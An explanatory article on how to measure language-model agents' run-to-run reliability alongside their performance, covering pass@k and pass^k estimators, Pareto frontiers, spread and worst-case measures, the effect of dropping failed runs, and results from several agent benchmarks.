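# Reliability and performance of language-model agents: how plotting one against the other exposes unstable high scorers

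## What an agent's performance and reliability are

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which works through a task in many steps by calling tools, and the software that runs it. It might look up an order and issue a refund, or open a spreadsheet and correct a formula. An agent can get different results when it repeats the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of desktop-computing tasks. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so on roughly 42% it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

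Performance is how well an agent does its tasks, usually reported as an average. Reliability is how far a user can count on that performance from one occasion to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability broadly, to include consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the instructions or tools, the ability to predict when the agent will fail, and limits on the harm a failure does. In its narrower and more common sense, reliability means only consistency, which evaluators measure by running the same task repeatedly. Evaluators can plot reliability against performance and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The plot is useful because an agent with a high average or median score can still be too unreliable to work without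 supervision.

### Agents, configurations and runs

The software around the model is the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. It supplies the tools, decides what text the model sees at each step and carries out the actions the model requests. An evaluator therefore always measures a combination of model, harness and settings, rather than the model alone. For example, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults taken from public code repositories. The model Devstral-2 fixed 63.5% of them in one harness and 34.9% in another.

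A run is one complete attempt by a configuration at one task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this a trial, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) call it a sample in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

Runs differ partly because a language model does not normally give a fixed answer. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how widely it draws. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which should make every run identical, but Bjarnason and colleagues still got different scores from repeated evaluations at that setting. One reason is that computers round their results, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server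 is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. Runs also differ because conditions outside the model vary, such as when a tool responds late or a customer words the same request differently.

### Scores over repeated runs

Let p be the probability that a run succeeds for a given configuration and task. Milletarì and Kundu treat p as a fixed but unknown number, and the outcome of each run as random. For the same configuration, p can vary widely between tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three short programming problems that one of its models solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

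An evaluator estimates p by running the agent n times on a task and counting the successes, c. The success rate is c/n, which is also the mean score if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Averaging the success rate over all the tasks in a test gives pass@1. Many published pass@1 figures are based on a single run per task, so they don't show whether a second run would have had the same result.

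When a grader gives marks instead of a pass or a fail, the mean, median and success rate can diverge. Suppose an agent repeats a task ten times and a grader marks each run out of 100. Seven runs score 88, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 and 95, and the other three crash and score 0. The mean is 64.3, and the median, or middle score, is 90.5. If a useful result needs at least 80 marks, the success rate is 70%. A second agent that scores between 84 and 89 on all ten runs has a lower median but a success rate of 100%. The three crashes hardly change the first agent's median because it depends only on the middle of the ranking. An evaluator who leaves the crashed runs out will report a median of 92. On a single pass/fail task, the median is even less informative, because it is a pass for any agent that passes more than half of its runs, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99.

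Two other measures cover repeated runs at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Independence depends on the test as well as the agent. It fails, for example, if one run alters a database that the next run uses.

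Since nobody knows p, evaluators work from the recorded runs. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these selections, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures, which gives the two estimators:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Both estimates need at least k runs, and C(c,k) is zero when c, the number of successes, is less than k. For example, if six of ten runs succeed and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Twenty of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 16.7%. Four contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 96.7%. Before the test, any three runs have probability p^3 of all succeeding, so the share of selections containing only successes equals p^3 on average over many repetitions of the test. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased.

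Putting c/n in place of p avoids the counting but gives biased estimates, which in the example are 21.6% for pass^3 and 93.6% for pass@3. Chen and colleagues showed the bias for pass@k. For pass^k, Milletarì and Kundu explain that the shortcut is equivalent to choosing runs with replacement, so one successful run can count two or three times as though it were new evidence. On average, this makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

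Even the unbiased estimators can be far off when n is small. Five successes in five runs give an estimated pass^5 of 100%, but an agent with p = 0.8 succeeds five times in a row about a third of the time.

### Two agents that both average 80%

For a set of tasks, an evaluator computes pass@k and pass^k for each task and then averages the results. The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can spread their successes over the tasks in very different ways.

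Two agents can each pass 80% of their runs but differ in reliability. The predictable agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so p, its probability of solving a given task, is either 1 or 0. The erratic agent has a p of 0.8 on every task.

| | Average (pass@1) | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic agent | 80% | 32.8% | 99.97% |

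The predictable agent gets the same result on all five attempts at a task. The erratic agent succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.8^5, or 32.8%, and fails five times in a row with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. The median score over repeats of the whole test doesn't distinguish the two agents either. On 100 tasks, the predictable agent scores 80 every time, while the erratic agent's score typically varies by about four points either way around a median of 80.

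The two agents are the extremes that a given average allows. An agent with an average of m has a pass^k between m^k and m. This cannot exceed m because p^k is never larger than p for any p between 0 and 1, and it cannot fall below m^k because p^k is a convex function of p (its graph curves upwards). By the same reasoning, the agent's pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k.

Real agents fall between the limits. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% for the coding model DeepSWE-preview in one of their harnesses. With that average, its pass^5 could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 34.4%, and it was 15.5%. Its pass@5 could have been anywhere from 34.4% to 87.9%, and it was 52.9%. Newer and stronger agents show the same pattern. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tool use, and a run earns credit only if it changes the product's records exactly as required. Kimi-K3 led the 11 models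 with an average of 73.79%. Its pass^3 was 58.82%, within a possible range of 40.2% to 73.8%. These agents almost always solve some tasks and almost never solve others, and on the tasks in between the outcome is largely luck.

The width of that band determines how an organisation can use an agent. Managers can give the predictable agent the four-fifths of tasks that it always solves and assign the rest to people. The erratic agent may fail on any task, so a person who wants to catch its 20 or so failures in every 100 tasks has to check all 100. Rabanser and colleagues make this argument about agents with equal accuracy, on the condition that the tasks on which the agent fails are identifiable as well as fixed. That condition is demanding, because if the tasks that defeat the predictable agent look just like the others, repeated testing will identify them only among tasks that someone has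 already tried. For a stream of new tasks, managers would be hardly better off than with the erratic agent.

Inconsistency also causes problems that a count of failures does not capture. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an insurance agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. One decision may well be correct, but the inconsistency raises a question of liability and gives the customer good reason to distrust the insurer.

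How much reliability matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's output before it takes effect. A programmer who reads each suggestion from a coding assistant can reject the bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten can be tolerable when the agent only assists a person, but not when it works on its own.

### Where the two measures came from

If checking is easy and a failed attempt does no damage, the erratic agent is the better of the two. If it tries each task five times and keeps an attempt that passes the check, it will solve practically every task, while the predictable agent stays at 80%. Code generation comes close to these conditions, and pass@k began there.

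Chen and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, credit the measure to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Originally, an evaluator generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on what a program does. These results varied a great deal between evaluations, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and applied the estimator above for values of k up to 100.

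Their results also show how much pass@k depends on the checker. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of 164 Python problems with a single attempt. When it made 100 attempts and unit tests picked out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose, from 100 attempts, the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved only 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts disappeared without tests to identify a correct program, so a high pass@k describes what an agent can achieve together with a way of checking its work.

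Customer service usually offers no such means. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for this kind of work. In their test, a language model plays a customer, and the agent must follow the company's written policy while it looks up and changes records. One simulated shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, the shopper will take whichever saves more money. The run passes only if the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and tells the shopper both amounts. Nobody can discard a mistaken exchange in favour of a better attempt, so a success on another run would not help this shopper.

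Each time a τ-bench task is repeated, the customer's request and the database stay the same, but the conversation can vary because a language model also plays the customer. Pass^k thus measures whether the agent can handle the same request in all k runs. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, passed about 61% of its runs in the retail part of the test, but its pass^8 there was about 25%.

Succeeding eight times in a row is still a mild requirement for a business that gets the same request thousands of times. An agent with a p of 0.99 on every task has a pass^8 of 92%, but only a 37% chance of completing 100 repeats of one task without a failure.

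## How a reliability-performance plot is built and read

Each point on a reliability-performance plot represents one configuration. The horizontal axis usually shows median performance, and the vertical axis shows a measure of reliability, such as the share of runs that reach a useful score. The best configurations therefore lie towards the top right. An unstable high scorer lies at the bottom right, although it would rank near the top by median performance alone.

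### From repeated runs to a point

The evaluator first fixes the configuration. The harness needs as much attention as the model, because it may perform much of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately faulty service, removes the duplicates and submits a clean set. In the original harness, fixed code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records. Seven models attempted one of the tasks in that harness, and all submitted identical data. When the researchers left these steps to the models, average scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 1. A plot made with the original harness would have shown seven very different models at a single point.

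A bad grader can be just as misleading. ComtradeBench's original grader scored the form of a submission and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave a set of invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct records. An agent that invented its data every time would have looked both capable and reliable.

Next, the evaluator runs every configuration on every task the same number of times. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives each agent three attempts to speed up a server that runs a language model. In one scenario, 8 of the 15 agents moved by more than a full quartile of the ranking between attempts. Three runs therefore locate a point only roughly, so a careful plot includes error bars.

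Every run then gets a score, including runs that crashed or ran out of time. Zero is the simplest score for a failed run. *InferenceBench* gives a run that leaves the server unusable the same score as the unimproved baseline, which is lenient, since most owners would prefer a slow server to one that doesn't work. The score chosen for failed runs doesn't change the success rate as long as it is below the success threshold, and it affects the median only if about half the runs fail. It has a larger effect on the mean and on measures of spread. If a run fails because the evaluator's equipment broke, the evaluator can fairly repeat it, provided that the rule for repeating runs was set before the test.

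As with pass^k, the evaluator averages over tasks only at the end, because pooling all the runs first would confuse instability with differences in task difficulty. An agent that always scores 90 on one task and 30 on another is stable, but its pooled scores are 60 points apart. If the evaluator takes the median over tasks instead of over runs, an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing that median, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

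Three invented agents, A, B and C, show how the measures behave. Each agent attempts one task ten times, a grader marks each run out of 100, and a run succeeds if it scores 70 or more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 92, 91, 90, 90, 89, 88, 10, 5, 0, 0 | 80, 79, 78, 78, 77, 77, 76, 75, 75, 74 | 100 eight times, 0 twice |
| Median | 88.5 | 77 | 100 |
| Mean | 55.5 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Success rate | 60% | 100% | 80% |
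| Interquartile range | 85 | 3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 42.3 | 1.8 | 40 |
| Worst run | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 0 | 74.5 | 0 |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. With ten runs, it is the gap between the third-highest and third-lowest scores, though some software interpolates and gives slightly different figures. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so it depends on every run.

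### Dominance and the frontier

For a configuration x, let m(x) be its median performance and r(x) its reliability, with higher values better on both. If the evaluator uses a measure of spread, r(x) is the spread with a minus sign. Configuration x dominates configuration y if

m(x) ≥ m(y) and r(x) ≥ r(y), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

The Pareto frontier consists of every configuration that no other configuration dominates. To find it, the evaluator lists the configurations from highest median to lowest, puts the more reliable first where medians are equal, and keeps each one that is more reliable than everything above it. If reliability means success rate, C comes first, with a median of 100 and a success rate of 80%. A comes next, but C dominates it because A's success rate is only 60%. B has the lowest median but a success rate of 100%, so it joins C on the frontier.

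A fails four times in ten, but B does not dominate it because A has the higher median. If the evaluator had tested only A and B, both would have been on the frontier. Being on the frontier therefore means only that no other agent in the test was better on both measures.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used such a frontier to compare the accuracy of language-model agents with their cost. They ran each agent five times on 164 short programming problems and plotted its mean accuracy against its mean total cost. One published agent, LATS, cost over 50 times more than a simple strategy that called GPT-4 again, at a gradually higher temperature, whenever its program failed the example tests. Yet even the most accurate published agent was not significantly more accurate than the simple strategy. The papers that introduced these agents did not report cost as a main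 result, so readers could not see how little accuracy the extra spending added. Kapoor and colleagues note that the same method works for other measures, such as response time.

Their frontier is stricter than the definition above in that it must be convex. A user can always combine two agents by choosing between them at random for each task, and the combination's expected accuracy and cost lie on a straight line between the two agents' points. An agent that is less accurate than such a combination at the same cost is therefore not worth using. This requirement excluded the agent that called GPT-4 just once per problem. Their frontier is also more lenient in one respect, since they remove an agent only if another is significantly better on both measures, so that small sampling differences don't decide which agents are on the frontier.

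The argument for a convex frontier works for means and success rates but fails for medians. Suppose a user sends half the tasks to B and half to C. The success rate is 90%, halfway between the two agents' rates. The median is 78.5, below the halfway value of 88.5, because B's scores and C's two zeros together make up 60% of the runs, and the middle of the combined list falls among B's scores. On a plot with a median axis, a straight line between two points therefore includes results that no mixture of the two agents will achieve.

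### Spread as the reliability axis

If the evaluator replaces the success rate with the interquartile range, C appears perfect. It has a median of 100 and an interquartile range of 0, so it dominates both A and B. Its two failures affect neither measure because they fall in the lowest quarter of its runs. Any agent that scored 100 on more than three-quarters of its runs would also appear perfect, whatever it scored on the rest.

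Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, faced this problem before language-model agents were common. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) presented median performance alongside several measures of reliability. They measured spread by the interquartile range and added a measure of the worst results, because the interquartile range leaves out the tails of the distribution. They applied both measures to separate training runs of the same algorithm and to repeated trials of a single trained program, which more closely resemble repeated runs of an agent.

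On a set of simulated movement tasks, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but the programs they trained did relatively badly on all the reliability measures after training. On 60 Atari video games, the algorithm Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases significantly. Chan and colleagues concluded that researchers need to inspect reliability as a separate dimension from mean or median performance. They showed the results as rankings in adjacent charts, without marking a frontier. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses their measures. An early scatter plot of language-model configurations, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), has a different type of failure on each axis and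 no axis for performance.

The standard deviation does reflect C's failures. It is 40 for C, 42.3 for A and 1.8 for B. On a plot of median against standard deviation, B and C again form the frontier, and C again dominates A.

However, an agent that fails consistently does well on every measure of spread. An agent that scored 0 on all ten runs would have a standard deviation of 0, which is lower than B's, so it would join B and C on the frontier. A success rate avoids this problem because an agent can raise it only by succeeding more often.

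The distinction also matters for real agents. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 31 planning and scheduling problems from paid consulting projects, running each model five times on each problem. A delivery scored zero if it broke any of the client's requirements. Otherwise, its score was its quality relative to the expert solution the client had accepted, which counted as 100%. Qwen3.8-Max averaged 78.0% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 77.4%, but the standard deviation over repeated runs of the same problem averaged 23.7 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 7.3 for Claude Opus 5. About 23% of Claude Opus 5's deliveries still broke a requirement, and its low spread means that it tended to fail on the same problems each time, like the predictable agent in the earlier example.

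Some evaluators measure instability by comparing an agent's best and worst runs. For pass/fail tasks, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) calls pass@3 "aptitude" and the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 "unreliability."

### Worst runs and the choice of threshold

Someone who mainly worries about very bad runs might plot the worst run's score. In the example, B's worst run scored 74, while A's and C's scored 0. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for agents that build data-processing programs, with three runs per task. For the model Hy3, the best of the three runs averaged 70.5 out of 100 and the worst averaged 43.7.

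An agent's worst run is easy to understand but depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent crashes 5% of the time, the chance of at least one crash is 40% in ten runs and over 99% in a hundred. More testing therefore tends to make an agent look worse, and two agents' worst runs are comparable only if both agents were run the same number of times.

The mean of the worst fifth of runs is less sensitive to the number of attempts. It is a form of conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that Chan and colleagues used for their worst results. For a chosen fraction α, it is the expected score given that the score falls in the lowest α of the distribution:

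CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ q_α]

where q_α is the score that marks off the lowest α. In the example, with α = 0.2, it is the mean of the two worst runs, which is 74.5 for B and 0 for both A and C. A fails twice as often as C, but the measure cannot show this because two scores of zero already fill the worst fifth.

Zhang and colleagues reported three measures for each model on ComtradeBench: the score of its worst run, the mean score of the worst fifth of its runs, and the share of its runs that scored above a threshold. Each model made 50 runs, ten on each of five tasks, with different generated data each time. The scores therefore reflect variation in the data and tasks as well as in the agent.

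| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Share of runs reaching 0.9 | 72% | 60% |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0 | 0.787 |

On a plot of the mean score against the share of runs scoring at least 0.9, GPT-5 dominates Claude Haiku 4.5. If reliability is instead measured by the mean of the worst fifth of runs, neither model dominates, because GPT-5 has the higher overall mean but scored lower in its worst runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would also put Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead on reliability, because all 50 of its runs would count as successes, while at least one GPT-5 run scored 0.

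The results for the invented agents are just as sensitive to the threshold. If a useful result needs 76 marks instead of 70, B's success rate falls from 100% to 70%, C's stays at 80%, and C dominates B. The threshold should therefore be based on the work the agent will do, and the evaluator should set it before looking at the scores, because an evaluator who sets it afterwards can choose which agent wins.

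Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting a performance profile, a curve that shows the success rate at every threshold. If one agent's curve is never below another's, as C's is never below A's, no threshold favours the second agent. The curves of B and C cross between thresholds of 75 and 76, so which of them succeeds more often depends on the threshold the user needs.

They also recommend the interquartile mean, as does *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It averages the middle half of the scores. It works well for summarising many tasks from a few runs, because one extreme score can't distort it and it varies less from test to test than the median. But it would give C a perfect 100, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores, which includes all of C's failures. Its robustness to outliers is therefore a disadvantage when the evaluator wants to find occasional failures.

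Wang and colleagues avoid a threshold by giving extra weight to low scores. If the scores are Z_1 to Z_N, their profile is

((Z_1^(1/α) + … + Z_N^(1/α)) / N)^α

for values of α from 1 to 3. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and raising α increases the penalty for low and uneven scores. Applied to the ten runs in the example, it gives C 80 and B 76.9 at α = 1. At α = 1.2, C has dropped to 76.5 and B has hardly moved, so B is ahead. By α = 3, C is down to 51.2. The profile shows how much a user has to care about failures before B becomes the better choice.

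### What happens if failed runs are left out

Dropping failed runs makes unreliable agents look reliable. If the evaluator keeps only the runs that scored at least 70, A's median rises from 88.5 to 90, its success rate becomes 100% and its interquartile range falls from 85 to 2. C then has a median of 100 and no recorded failures. Both agents now dominate B on either pair of axes, which puts B in last place even though it is the only agent that never failed.

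*OR-License* reports a real case of the same reversal. Among deliveries that met all the requirements, average quality across the 11 models ranged only from 96.9% to 101.0% of the expert standard. Counting failed deliveries as zero widened the range to 43.8% to 86.6%. GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest quality on successful deliveries but fell to tenth because only 63% of its deliveries met the requirements. Grok 4.6 rose from tenth to first because 88% of its deliveries met them. Wang and colleagues caution that the quality figures cover a different set of successful deliveries for each model, so they do not establish which model is better at finding good solutions.

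Some papers openly leave failed runs out of their plots. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2025) ran each agent configuration 16 times on a search for signs of a new particle in simulated collision data. Their plots, including the marked means and standard deviations, cover only successful runs. In the main comparison, GPT-5 completed all 16 runs, while GPT-4o completed only 5. GPT-4o's most common failure was formatting its results file incorrectly. The text gives these counts, but the plots show the 11 failures only as missing dots.

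Leaving out unfinished runs also favours some agents more than others. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test based on scientific software, a Qwen model used up its budget on 37.3% of its attempts. A Claude Haiku model never ran out of budget, but on 74.9% of its attempts the result was no better than the starting point. Dropping the unfinished runs would remove more than a third of Qwen's attempts, nearly all of them failures, and none of Haiku's.

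Such runs can be a large part of the data. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs ran out of budget before producing a score, and on every task a substantial share of configurations finished on some attempts but not on others. The analysis of scores also excludes seven extreme results from the 1,647 completed runs on one task. These would hardly change a median, but a measure of reliability should include them because a user would have received them. Capping them at a fixed worst score would keep them in the count without letting them dominate the mean.

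The quality of successful runs is still worth reporting separately because it helps explain where an agent loses points. Grok 4.6 finished 13.45 points below the expert standard. Wang and colleagues attribute 11.61 of those points to deliveries that broke a requirement and only 1.84 to weaker solutions among deliveries that met the requirements. A developer could therefore raise that agent's score far more by preventing failures than by improving its successful runs.

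### When the frontier shows a trade-off

In the original example, the frontier rules out A but leaves B and C. Choosing C over B raises the median from 77 to 100 but lowers the success rate from 100% to 80%. The better choice depends on how much better a perfect result is than an adequate one, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone would notice it.

A trade-off exists only where the frontier slopes, so that gaining on one measure means losing on the other. If one configuration is best on both, the frontier is a single point and there is no trade-off. Among the eight models compared on ComtradeBench, Claude Fable 5 had both the highest mean score (0.974) and the highest worst-run score (0.824), so a user choosing among them on those two measures would face no trade-off.

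The choice of axes can create or remove a trade-off in the same data. In the results from *OR-License*, Grok 4.6 had both the highest share of deliveries that met the requirements and the highest average score with failures counted as zero, so it is alone on the frontier when those are the axes. If the standard deviation over repeated runs replaces the success rate, Claude Opus 5 is also on the frontier, because its average score is about 9 points lower but its standard deviation is 7.3 points rather than 13.0. If the plot sets the success rate against the quality of successful deliveries alone, GPT-5.6 Sol, Hy4 preview and GLM-5.3-Flash join Grok 4.6 on the frontier. However, their quality scores are only about 3 points higher than Grok 4.6's, which is weak evidence of a trade-off when run-to-run spreads in quality range from 15 to 41 points.

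Even a clear downward slope describes only the tested configurations. A new configuration may beat them on both measures, so the slope does not show that making an agent more reliable must lower its performance. An upward trend across all the points needs similar caution, because both coordinates come from the same runs. Each failure scored as zero lowers both the success rate and the mean, and enough of them will lower the median too. Reliability and performance would therefore tend to rise together even if every agent's successful runs were equally good.

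## Repeated tests scored pass or fail

The most direct way to measure run-to-run stability is to test an agent configuration on each task several times under the same conditions and record only whether each run passes. The evaluator can then sort the tasks into those the agent always passes, sometimes passes, and never passes.

The sorting is rougher with fewer runs. An agent with a 37% chance of passing a task has about a 5% chance of passing it three times in a row. It would need an 86% chance on each run to be as likely to pass 20 times in a row.

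### The first results, from τ-bench

τ-bench, the customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The airline's rules are more complicated than the shop's. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline doesn't allow, and the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. GPT-4o passed about 35% of its airline runs, compared with 61% in retail.

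τ-bench accepts only one final database state per task, so each request must have a single correct outcome. To find ambiguous requests, the researchers ran every retail task more than 40 times with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, and inspected those it rarely or never passed. Ambiguous requests can make the scoring unfair and make a consistent agent appear erratic. If a simulated customer can reasonably choose either of two payment methods, for example, the final database will differ between runs.

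If GPT-4o's chance of passing were 61% on every retail task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 2% of them. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, so many of its failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Other researchers have since corrected some of the tasks, and in a successor, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the shared system. Two tests from 2026 use the same repeated design with newer models and different work.

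### Three runs at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. The tasks come from more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants agreed to share. The agent gets a short request and a workspace with a median of 188 files, some out of date or contradictory. On 90 tasks, a language model grades the result against 5 to 13 criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Ordinary code tests grade the other 10.

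The researchers combined 12 models with five harnesses, leaving out one pairing that would have required changes to the harness. They tested the remaining 59 pairs at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model deliberates. Each pair ran every task three times at each level, for a total of 53,100 runs.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the highest average pass rate, 62.5%. Across sets of three runs with the same task, harness and effort level, it passed at least once in 75.1% and all three times in 48.8%. If its chance of passing had been 62.5% on every task, those figures would have been 94.7% and 24.4%.

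| Result of three runs | GPT-6 Astra | Expected with a 62.5% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Some pass, some fail | 26.3% | 70.3% |
| All fail | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The difference arises because Astra tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. About two-thirds of its failed runs were on tasks that it failed in all three runs. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, only 14% would have been.

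The mixed sets also show how well one run predicts another. In a mixed set, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so about 17.5% of all pairs disagree, compared with 46.9% if every task were equally hard. This implies that when Astra passed a task on one run, it passed on another run about 86% of the time, compared with only about 23% when it failed the first.

The pattern holds within a single harness, so it isn't a product of averaging over harnesses. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, Astra passed 64.7% of its runs. It passed all three runs in 54.7% of sets, about twice the 27% expected if every run had the same chance of passing.

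Three failures don't prove that the agent can't do a task. If Astra had a 30% chance of passing a task, it would fail all three runs about a third of the time. Some repeated failures also have more to do with the criteria than with the main work. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria on naming source files and avoiding out-of-date information, Astra's success rate rose to 74.7%, so about a third of its failed runs had failed only on those criteria.

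Totals for the whole test hide much of the remaining instability. Koc and colleagues describe run-to-run variation as small because the overall success rate hardly changed across the three attempts. The median standard deviation across pairs of model and harness was 2 percentage points. For Astra in the Hermes harness, it was 0.3 points around an average of 64.7%, yet Astra passed all three runs in only 51.3% of its sets there. Different tasks failed on different attempts, and the changes cancelled out in the total.

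### How far the harness changes the ranking

The five harnesses were OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Averaged over the 11 models that ran in all of them, their success rates ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in success rates and the harness for 0.4%, partly because some of the models were very weak. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%.

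The harness can greatly affect an individual model's pass rate. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of its runs in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its average over all five harnesses. Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, was 9.2 points below its average in Claude Code and left no files in 18.9% of those runs. The order of the leading models also changed with the harness. Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but 7.6 points behind it in Claude Code.

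The order of the harnesses means little. Only 0.2 points separated OpenClaw, in first place, from Codex, in fourth, and removing the criteria on sources and out-of-date information swapped them, with Codex at 62.7% and OpenClaw at 61.2%. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw and several of his co-authors maintain OpenClaw, so they deserve credit for publishing the analysis in which it drops.

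The results can also go on a reliability-performance plot, with pass^3 on the vertical axis. Pass@1 has to replace the median on the horizontal axis because the median of pass/fail scores is so uninformative. Of the 59 pairs, only Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes (65.3% pass@1, 53.0% pass^3) and Astra in Codex (64.7% and 54.7%) are on the Pareto frontier. Their pass^3 scores differ by five sets out of 300, too few to establish a trade-off.

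A larger difference appears lower down the plot. In OpenClaw, Muse Wonder Full passed 48.7% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3%, so a table of average scores would show them as practically equal. Their pass^3 figures, however, were 24.3% and 32.3%.

### When the judge is a language model

GPT-6.1 Sol graded the 90 tasks that had written criteria. It was also one of the 12 models tested and finished third with 61.4%. If it tends to give higher grades to answers written in its own style, that score is too high.

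Koc and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators on 278 decisions about single criteria, and the two agreed on 89.9%. The annotators confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A mistaken fail matters especially under this marking scheme, because a single one fails a run that met every other criterion.

Measuring stability depends even more on whether the judge gives the same verdict twice. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Such a judge can make a consistent agent look erratic. If an agent does correct work on every run and the judge passes correct work 95% of the time, the measured pass^3 will be about 86%. Some of Astra's mixed sets probably come from the judge's inconsistency.

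### Twenty runs at business tasks

Thinkingbox, a test from Microsoft, avoids most of this problem by checking databases. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which are set at five invented companies: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes the company's records, following the company's policy. A run passes only if the final database matches the expected one exactly. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message.

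In one failed run, a newly promoted support lead at the bank asked for write access to an administration panel. The bank's policy treats a change of access level as a new request. The agent tried to grant the access directly, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access, and the agent did not recover.

Each model attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times, for 10,140 runs per model. The paper's summary gives the strongest model, GPT-5.4, a pass@1 of 65.36% and a pass^20 of 25.25%. Pass@1 is the share of runs that passed, and pass^20 is the share of tasks (128 of 507) that the model passed on all 20 runs. In the full results, Claude Opus 5 has a slightly higher pass@1 of 66.50%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

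The full results also give GPT-5.4 a higher pass^20, of 30.62%. Li and colleagues calculated this figure by raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power, the biased shortcut described earlier. A task that the agent passed 19 times out of 20 therefore contributes 0.95^20, or 36%. They chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task the agent failed even once, which makes weaker models hard to tell apart. However, the 47.53% listed for Claude Opus 5 in the same column equals its strict count of 241 tasks out of 507, so the column appears to mix two methods. The task counts are a safer basis for comparison.

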